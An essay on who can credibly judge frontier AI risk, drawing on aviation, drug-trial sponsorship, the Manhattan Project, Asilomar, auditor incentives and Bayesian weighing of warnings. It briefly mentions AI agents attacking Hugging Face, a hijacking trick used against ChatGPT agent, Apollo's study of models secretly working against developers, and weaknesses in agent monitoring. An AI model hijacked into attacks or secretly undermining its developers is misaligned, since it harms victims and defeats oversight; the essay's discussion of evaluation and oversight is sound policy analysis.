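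Frontier AI developers in the United States have more freedom than Boeing had, because they don't need a certificate before they release a model. Amodei wants a regulator that could block a release. Boeing's history suggests that such a regulator would achieve little if it learned about models mainly from the companies that sell them. This is a good argument for the part of his plan that would put evaluators inside those companies.

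Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Its regulators have detailed standards based on decades of accidents, and a crash quickly makes it obvious that something is wrong. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, authorities around the world grounded the plane, but nobody could take an AI model out of use once thieves had copied it.

### Studies paid for by drug companies

Challenger and the 737 MAX are famous because people died, so they are a poor guide to how often self-assessment goes wrong. Medicine is a better guide, because companies pay for many studies of their own products and other people pay for studies of similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 75 papers. Each paper compared studies of drugs or medical devices by who had paid for them.

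Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, based on 25 of the papers. So if 50 in every 100 other studies had favourable results, we would expect about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies to have them. The overall conclusions of sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to favour the product, based on 29 papers. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

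This doesn't necessarily mean that the companies distorted anything, because they might pay to test drugs they have good reason to think will work. But that wouldn't easily explain another of Cochrane's findings, based on six papers, that the conclusions of sponsored studies were about 17 per cent less likely than those of other studies to agree with their own results.

Most of the usual checks for poor methods didn't reveal the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random, for example, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the choice of question, the analysis and the selective reporting of good results. A company could, for instance,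 compare its new drug with too small a dose of an old one in an otherwise perfect trial. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" (University of Sydney, 2017).

AI developers have similar opportunities to bias the results when they test their own models, and an outsider who confirmed that every test was run correctly could still miss the bias. However, Cochrane's main figures are about whether products work, while a system card is mostly about whether a model is dangerous. The closest equivalent in medicine is a study's findings on harm. Only four papers had compared sponsors' findings on harm with those of other researchers, and the results were so uncertain that sponsors might report reassuring findings either much more often or somewhat less often.

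Nobody could yet repeat Cochrane's comparison for AI, because independent studies of frontier models are rare and many depend on the developer for access. A drug trial's sponsor also controls its own trial, but doctors and regulators can compare it with trials run by others, and a regulator can refuse to approve the drug. Applying Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 to AI developers' system cards would therefore be a guess.

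### The scientists who built the bomb

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, urged the American government not to drop it on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they proposed showing it to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. One of the seven, Leo Szilard, had helped persuade the government to begin work on the bomb in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one.

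Their technical forecasts were fairly good. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later. They expected bombs with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years. The first test, five weeks after they wrote, was already about that powerful, so they had underestimated the weapon even though they were trying to alarm the government. Their political forecast is much harder to judge, because the arms race that followed might also have happened after a harmless demonstration.

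Other scientists with similar knowledge gave the opposite advice. Five days later, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi (1945) wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Both groups gave policy advice while correctly acknowledging the limits of their expertise. The panel claimed no "special competence" in political or military problems, and Franck's group had said that it did not presume to speak with authority on policy.

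*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports how 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory voted in a July poll. Forty-six per cent wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender, and 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present. Another 15 per cent wanted whatever use would end the war fastest at the least human cost, and 11 per cent wanted a public demonstration but no military use. The remaining 2 per cent wanted to keep the weapon secret and not use it in the war. The most popular option could have included bombing a Japanese target, so it would be wrong to say that most of the scientists agreed with Franck.

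Szilard (1945) then tried to reach President Truman directly with *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Sixty-nine others at the laboratory signed it. The petition went through official channels to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who did not send it to the Secretary of War until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

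Even if Truman had read it, it might have made no difference. On 1 June, before Franck's group had written anything, a government committee had already recommended that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Groves also wanted to act against Szilard, and on 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking incriminating information about him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). The museum says that few of the signers could continue working on weapons after the war, though some no longer wanted to.

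These scientists had no financial stake in the bomb and could expect trouble for speaking up, so it is hard to doubt their sincerity. They had much of the technical information, but the army controlled both the decision and the route by which a warning could reach the president. An AI company's chief executive is in nearly the opposite position. Amodei can postpone a training run, so when he warns about AI, people can reasonably ask what he will do about it. Szilard's closest counterparts are the employees who signed the July 2026 statement, but unlike him, they could publish it, and at least two of their employers supported it.

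The scientists built the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, and some AI developers give a similar reason for their own work. Germany was defeated before the bomb was ready, but the project continued. The two cases differ in how much people agree about the danger. Everyone involved in 1945 agreed that an atomic bomb would kill huge numbers of people, and argued about when to use it, while people still disagree about whether advanced AI would be that dangerous.

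### Gene splicing and Asilomar

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, had more control over what happened next. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. The course's teacher worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg couldn't rule it out, so he paused the work. By 1973 other researchers had used the new technique to make *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice.

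In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter in the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

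Many scientists protested, but they all seem to have complied. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". He had led the call for it, but National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and decided that the research should continue under strict guidelines. (The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 meeting on AI principles at the same place.)

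The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, issued the guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines matched each kind of experiment with a level of protection. The lowest level required only ordinary good laboratory practice, while the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Congress never passed a law to restrict the research.

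The fears now look greatly exaggerated. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were right. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years and no disaster followed, so the guidelines can't explain that record. According to the history of science magazine Distillations, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". That seems unfair to a group that had almost no data and gave up only a few months. But it does mean that leading experts can sincerely warn about their own work, at some personal sacrifice, and be wrong.

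The moratorium is the favorite precedent of campaigners for an AI pause, and it lasted about as long as the pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. But Berg's letter had practical advantages over the institute's. It listed the experiments it covered, and its signatories proposed a conference where scientists would decide what to do next. The signatories were also stopping their own work and asking others to join them. Later experiments then let researchers find out whether the danger was real. AI researchers can learn from existing models too, but the feared danger comes mainly from stronger ones, which they can't study without building them.

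Money is an even bigger difference. A publicly funded biologist who waited seven months might lose a discovery to a rival, but didn't have investors expecting a product. Still, commercial interests were more involved than is usually described. Yi (2025) points out in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew about it. The patent covered work by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

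Berg recalled that the scientists at Asilomar also had a stake in "not … leaving the rules for conducting the research to be set by others". Critics have complained that the meeting dealt with technical safety and left out ethics, biological weapons and most of the people the technology might affect. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted a say, and in 1976 it debated a total ban on the research that would have covered Harvard and MIT (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015)). The safety judgment made at Asilomar turned out well, but that doesn't settle whether biologists should have been the ones to make it.

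Berg doubted that the model would work again. He wrote that newer controversies were often "beset with economic self-interest", which made agreement much less likely. Yi notes that in the late 1970s, when companies and universities in Berg's own field were racing to produce human insulin from bacteria, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the rules that had come out of Asilomar. AI developers were already in a commercial race when they wrote their first safety frameworks, and they have no common funder who can cut off their money.

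## Who else could judge, and are they more reliable?

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, believes that Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI but doesn't want him to decide how fast the industry moves. Five days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. The rules Amodei proposed all suited Anthropic, which had already adopted the kind of testing it wanted the government to impose on its rivals. Karpf expected Anthropic to revise the rules whenever they got in its way. He thought existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

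In November Amodei asked Congress for a regulator that could block a model, so Karpf's further claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is out of date. But Karpf's main argument still holds. Commercial pressure can distort a chief executive's intentions, however good they are, and he may not notice.

One objection to relying on outsiders is that they can't do the job. Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Amodei, claims that nobody outside a frontier company has the expertise. Karpf has a similar worry. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator with the same skills but a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. An evaluator without those skills would be no match for the company.

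Yet some outsiders have the skills. METR hires people who might otherwise work for frontier developers, although its founder, Barnes, says that the companies' soaring pay makes this harder. Governments have capable people too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

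Access is a bigger obstacle. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of which involved a partnership with a company. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and study without permission. METR would need permission to study an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What each judge can see and stop

| Judge | What it can see | Who pays | Can it publish freely? | Can it stop a model? |
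|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and British government institutes | Whatever a developer agrees to share, sometimes before release | Taxpayers | Not companies' secrets | No |
| European Commission | Documents and models, on demand | Taxpayers | Not companies' secrets | Yes, in the European market |
| Third-party evaluators | Whatever a developer agrees to share, or any model the public can use | Donors, or the developers that hire them | Usually subject to agreed redactions | No |
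| Licensed auditors | Whatever the law requires a company to show | Usually the company under audit | Depends on the law | Only if a regulator acts on their findings |
| Embedded evaluators | Some internal systems, records and staff | Donors, or the developer | Subject to redactions, and sometimes to approval | No |
| Courts | Any relevant evidence a judge orders a party to produce | Taxpayers and the parties | Judgments are normally public | Yes, though usually after some harm |

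CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. Neither needs to please a paying customer, but a developer that disliked their results could stop giving them early access to its models.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Without the developer's consent, it can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has much less power over a model that a company uses only internally, though Amodei worries about internal use at least as much as public release. The Commission also needs outside help, and its AI Office has a contract with METR for advice on how to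 assess the risk of losing control of AI.

Courts can obtain evidence that no evaluator sees, including executives' emails. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack asks for an injunction as well as penalties, so a judge could order OpenAI to change how it operates. But a lawsuit takes years, and no company could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceeded the company's value. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed every safety rule. Thezvi agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough by itself because the incentives are misaligned.

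Licensed auditors are mostly still a plan. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California plans a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a company find an auditor, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from choosing a lenient one. Six companies promised to use outside auditors in September's White House accord, but no law backs that promise.

As of December 2026, a government institute or evaluator that finds a frontier model too dangerous can say so, within the limits of its agreement, but only the Commission and the courts can make the company act.

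### Evaluators with a desk inside

Anthropic has made the furthest-reaching appointment so far. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

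Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what the company removed. That right is valuable, but a redaction can still remove the central part of a finding. When METR estimated in November how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, the public didn't see the most important evidence.

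Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, but can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only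 internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks its job looks much like contract work.

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but the access granted is well short of that. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a team and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, says he asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over access after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. The three have reason to resent the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

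Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Before the Hugging Face attack, the important evidence was that one team had seen warning signs while another let the tests resume. An evaluator might learn of a similar failure only from a conversation, and would then struggle to report it under this rule.

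Thezvi is still glad that OpenAI has let these groups in, since nobody forced it to. But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf answered that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Karpf thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company, before it collapsed in a fraud scandal. Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, either from the government or from organisations it licenses, so he seems to accept Karpf's point about legal compulsion. No American law yet gives evaluators a right to enter.

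### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants used to choose their auditors and pay them directly. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

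The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, beginning in 2009. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many auditors had simply written down a number just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was really too high. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across several pollutants, and the worst polluters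 cut it most. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another, so this was a modest but real fall.)

The same auditing firms behaved differently under the two systems, which is good evidence that an auditor's incentives can matter more than their character. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a central pool, for example, might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the readings.

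AI companies and their evaluators could copy much of this. A regulator could choose the evaluator for each model, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The cost would not be prohibitive. A levy of 0.5 per cent on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $80 million. By comparison, METR's *Updates* records that METR raised around $71 million in commitments from all its donors over roughly six months.

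At present Apollo Research comes closest to the old Gujarat system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a market rate, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of that company. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still has a reason to please clients who might hire it again. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers still choose their evaluator, so METR could lose its access to Anthropic if it annoyed the company too much.

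The comparison with Gujarat's pollution audits has limits. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same kind of instrument, but evaluators disagree about how to measure whether a model has harmful aims. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, while only a handful of groups can assess a frontier model. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant for what an honest auditor found, which is probably why the plants cut their pollution. An honest report on an American AI model would have less effect as long as nobody in Washington could act on it.

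### Friends and funders

Many critics say the evaluators are too close to Anthropic to judge it. Just after Amodei's September essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had helped to fund METR through his charities with money from his Anthropic shares. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the claim. Hot Air went further, saying the outside auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but "not functionally so".

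Some of the people who invested in Anthropic have also helped to fund METR, an organisation that evaluates the company. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, the charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round.

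The route Bass himself described is less certain. METR's list doesn't name Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, or the grant-maker he funds, Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and refers to "many others". Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That answers the suggestion that he is enriching himself, but the foundation would still have more to give away if its shares rose. According to Protos, a stake of the size Forbes estimated could have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May.

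METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In an earlier, undated appeal for money, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees, within limits, and admitted that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR still uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models, and losing that access would hurt its research.

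METR's social ties to AI companies are closer than its financial ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works in a building shared with some of them. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

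Evaluators have tried to set a common standard through the twelve-member AI Evaluator Forum, which says frontier companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds many of the same people and donors behind the Forum's members. One member, Guidelight, is run by Page Hedley, OpenAI's former policy adviser. But his unflattering account of OpenAI's leaders shows that a former job is weak evidence of loyalty.

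Bak-Coleman's criticism of the Forum's written rules is stronger. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he says the rules' check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the rules are lenient about ties through friends and family, and let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while negotiating for a job at the company they are evaluating. The Forum could fix this by adding one sentence to the rules and requiring a waiting period.

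None of these critics has shown that a donor or friend changed a finding. METR's published work gives some evidence against such influence. It has reported new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and it publicly disagreed with OpenAI about why agents attacked Hugging Face. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the public was missing. Still, METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith.

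Moving in the same circles as developers could also bias evaluators towards alarm. Many of METR's donors give because they fear that people will lose control of AI, and its staff often chose the work for the same reason. These evaluators might be too lenient with Anthropic and too quick to believe its account of the danger. The best protection against both biases is to have some evaluators from outside this community, including security engineers and biologists who don't share its assumptions. Government institutes can hire such people, but the institutes answer to politicians who have their own interests.

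### Whom the public trusts

Americans don't seem to trust either AI companies or the government, the two most obvious judges of AI's risks. In a 2025 Pew survey, 59 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. AI experts were more hopeful about AI than the public, but almost as doubtful about companies (55 per cent) and the government (53 per cent). Someone who distrusts AI companies may therefore not want a federal regulator to judge the risks instead.

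In a Gallup survey from the same year, 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release, far more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and before Anthropic and OpenAI appointed embedded evaluators, so opinion may have changed. Respondents may also have imagined experts with no ties to the industry. Gallup didn't ask whether they would still consider an evaluator independent if the developer had chosen it and could limit what it published.

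## How much should a warning change an outsider's mind?

Someone who can't test a frontier model has to learn about its dangers from what other people say and do. To judge a warning, an outsider has to ask how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were serious, and how likely if it weren't.

The likelihood ratio combines the two questions. It is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To use it, an outsider turns their belief into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and turns the result back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

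### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the danger is serious, meaning that AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless companies change course. An executive then gives a public warning. The outsider thinks the executive would do this with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious, and 0.6 if it weren't, because warnings also help to recruit staff. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious (0.9 ÷ 0.6). Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of about 14 per cent.

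In 1,000 cases like this one, the danger would be serious in 100, and the executive would warn of it in 90 of those. He would also give a warning in 540 of the other 900. Of the 630 warnings, 90 would be correct, which is again about 14 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability if the danger is serious | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
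| An executive's warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | About 14% |
| A researcher's resignation at personal cost | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |
| A company's reassurance | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | About 7.6% |

Although most researchers would stay even if the danger were serious, the resignation is the strongest evidence in the table because so few would leave if it weren't. The reassurance hardly matters because the company would probably have given it either way.

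### Ten signatures or one?

Suppose ten executives sign the same warning letter, and each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An outsider can't tell from the letter whether they formed their views independently. If they did, the outsider can multiply the ratios to get about 58, which raises a 10 per cent belief to about 86 per cent. But if nine of them copied the first, and would have done so whether or not he was right, their signatures add nothing and the belief rises only to about 14 per cent.

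The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that when we can predict with certainty that twenty people will agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one person's. Most groups are less predictable. If each of the nine other signers would follow the first with probability 0.95 when he was right and 0.9 when he was wrong, an outsider's belief would rise to about 21 per cent.

Another philosopher, Coady, rejects the general rule that dependent opinions are worthless in *When experts disagree*. He has a point, because people can use judgment in deciding whom to copy. If an engineer would have refused to follow a chief scientist she thought careless, her signature is some evidence that he isn't careless.

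### How sensible people end up copying

People can copy one another without being lazy or timid. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, using a simple model that fits an open letter fairly well. People decide one after another whether to sign. Each has a private hint about whether the danger is serious, and the hint is right more than half the time. Each can see what earlier people decided, but not their hints.

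Ann goes first and signs because her hint points to serious danger. If Bob's hint does too, he also signs. If it points the other way, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Bob signs, Carol knows that Ann's hint pointed to danger and that Bob's probably did, so she should sign whatever her own hint is. Her signature then reveals nothing about her hint. Everyone after her is in the same position and signs as well. Economists call this an information cascade.

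Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. When the hints are only slightly better than chance, there is a 75 per cent chance that a cascade has started after two people, and about a one in a thousand chance that none has started after ten. If each hint is right with probability *p*, the group settles on the right answer with probability *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²). A hint that is right 60 per cent of the time has a ratio of 1.5, like the executive's warning, and a group with such hints settles on the right answer only 63 per cent of the time. An outsider who saw an unbroken line of such signatures should raise a 10 per cent belief to about 16 per cent, whether the list had ten names or a thousand.

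So it matters what people saw before they signed. People are most likely to copy others when the best-known experts go first, since they have good reason to defer to them. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges couldn't simply follow the senior ones. Open letters, by contrast, usually list their most famous signatories first.

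A yes-or-no choice makes the problem worse because it hides how sure each person is. Cascades don't form when people's actions reflect even small differences in what they privately know, so the organisers of a letter could learn much more by asking each person for a probability before showing them any names. They could also publish how many people they asked, because a letter shows only those who agreed, whereas in the model everyone can also see who refused.

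### Statements against interest

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements. They make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that no reasonable person would have made them without believing them. People reason the same way about AI when they say that an executive's warning must be sincere because nobody would disparage his own product.

But a warning can harm one of a speaker's interests and serve another. When Amodei says that AI could cause a catastrophe, he may invite strict regulation and also attract researchers who want to work for a careful company. Even he would find it hard to add up these effects. That is why the executive in the example has a 0.6 chance of giving the warning when the danger isn't serious.

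Evan Hubinger's admission in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is a better example of a statement against interest. It could still have helped him by strengthening the case for giving his team more people and computing power. But that seems a weak motive for embarrassing his employer in public, so his statement deserves more weight than a general warning from an executive.

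### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone who didn't believe the claim would find the sacrifice too great. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains that people who care less about an issue aren't willing to make the sacrifice, so making it sets apart those who care more. How much a sacrifice reveals also depends on the person's wealth, so a billionaire who gives up $1 million may reveal less than a young researcher who gives up $100,000.

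CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished several kinds of costly signal in a 2023 paper on AI. One is a public promise that would be damaging to break. Anthropic's original promise to pause seemed to be one, but the company replaced it in February 2026 and still held a record share sale nine months later. Breaking the promise seems to have done the company little harm, so the promise was weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than it had appeared. Another kind is a cost that the sender can recover later, such as investment in models whose workings people can understand. Such models might also sell better, so even a company with no fear of AI could have a reason to invest in them.

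Companies can also give up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, because it was so good at hacking. Selected partners got access so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland. A company that thought its best model was harmless would rarely hold it back. But the announcement also advertised the model's abilities to potential customers, so the lost sales overstate what Anthropic gave up.

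Jacob Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believed what he said, because he gave up shares that he would have received two months later. But he could still have been wrong, as the biologists who halted their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974 apparently were.

The invented figures for the resignation combine two probabilities, that a researcher becomes convinced of the danger and that a convinced researcher resigns. Suppose the first is 0.75 if the danger is serious and 0.125 if it isn't, and the second is 40 per cent either way. Multiplying gives the 0.3 and 0.05 in the table. The 40 per cent cancels out of their ratio, so the ratio of 6 depends only on how much more likely researchers are to become convinced when the danger is serious. Now suppose that researchers pick up fear from their colleagues, and that half of them would become convinced even if the danger weren't serious.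 The ratio falls to 1.5, and the resignation is no stronger evidence than the executive's warning, however much the researcher gave up.

An outsider should also consider the people who stayed. A researcher who would resign with probability 0.3 if fears about AI are justified, and 0.05 if they aren't, would stay with probability 0.7 or 0.95, the same figures as for the company's reassurance. If colleagues decided independently, six who stayed would slightly more than cancel out one who left. Many people stay for the money or out of loyalty, so their staying is weaker evidence than these figures imply. But newspapers report the researcher who leaves and seldom mention those who stay, and a large company will probably lose someone to fear of AI whether or not the fear is justified.

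### The May 2023 statement

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which committed them to no specific action. On the day it appeared, Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. A sceptic who thinks it was might give an executive a 0.85 chance of signing even if the danger weren't serious. One executive's signature would then raise a 10 per cent belief that the danger is serious to only about 10.5 per cent. A believer might answer that it is strange for executives to link their own product with extinction unless they mean it, and put the chance at 0.3, in which case the same belief would rise to 25 per cent.

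For Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI company to promote, the dispute is more about whether they reached their views independently. The Center for AI Safety wanted worried experts to know how many others shared their concern, so it expected some people to sign because others had. A researcher who had worried privately for years and waited for others to sign has still formed her own opinion, and her signature should count in full. To discount it, a sceptic would have to show that the fear itself had spread from one person to another. Estimates of risk do spread this way to some extent, but when Hinton adjusted his public figure towards the views of people he respects, he lowered it.

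### The July 2026 letter

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the tools to slow AI down, so a signature alone doesn't show whether the signer expected anyone to need them.

By the end of the first day, 70 people had left comments on the *Pacing the Frontier* list, and their views differed widely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, says he is afraid of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Without their comments, the two signatures would look the same. The letter's mild wording probably won it more signatures, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence that the signer thinks the danger is serious.

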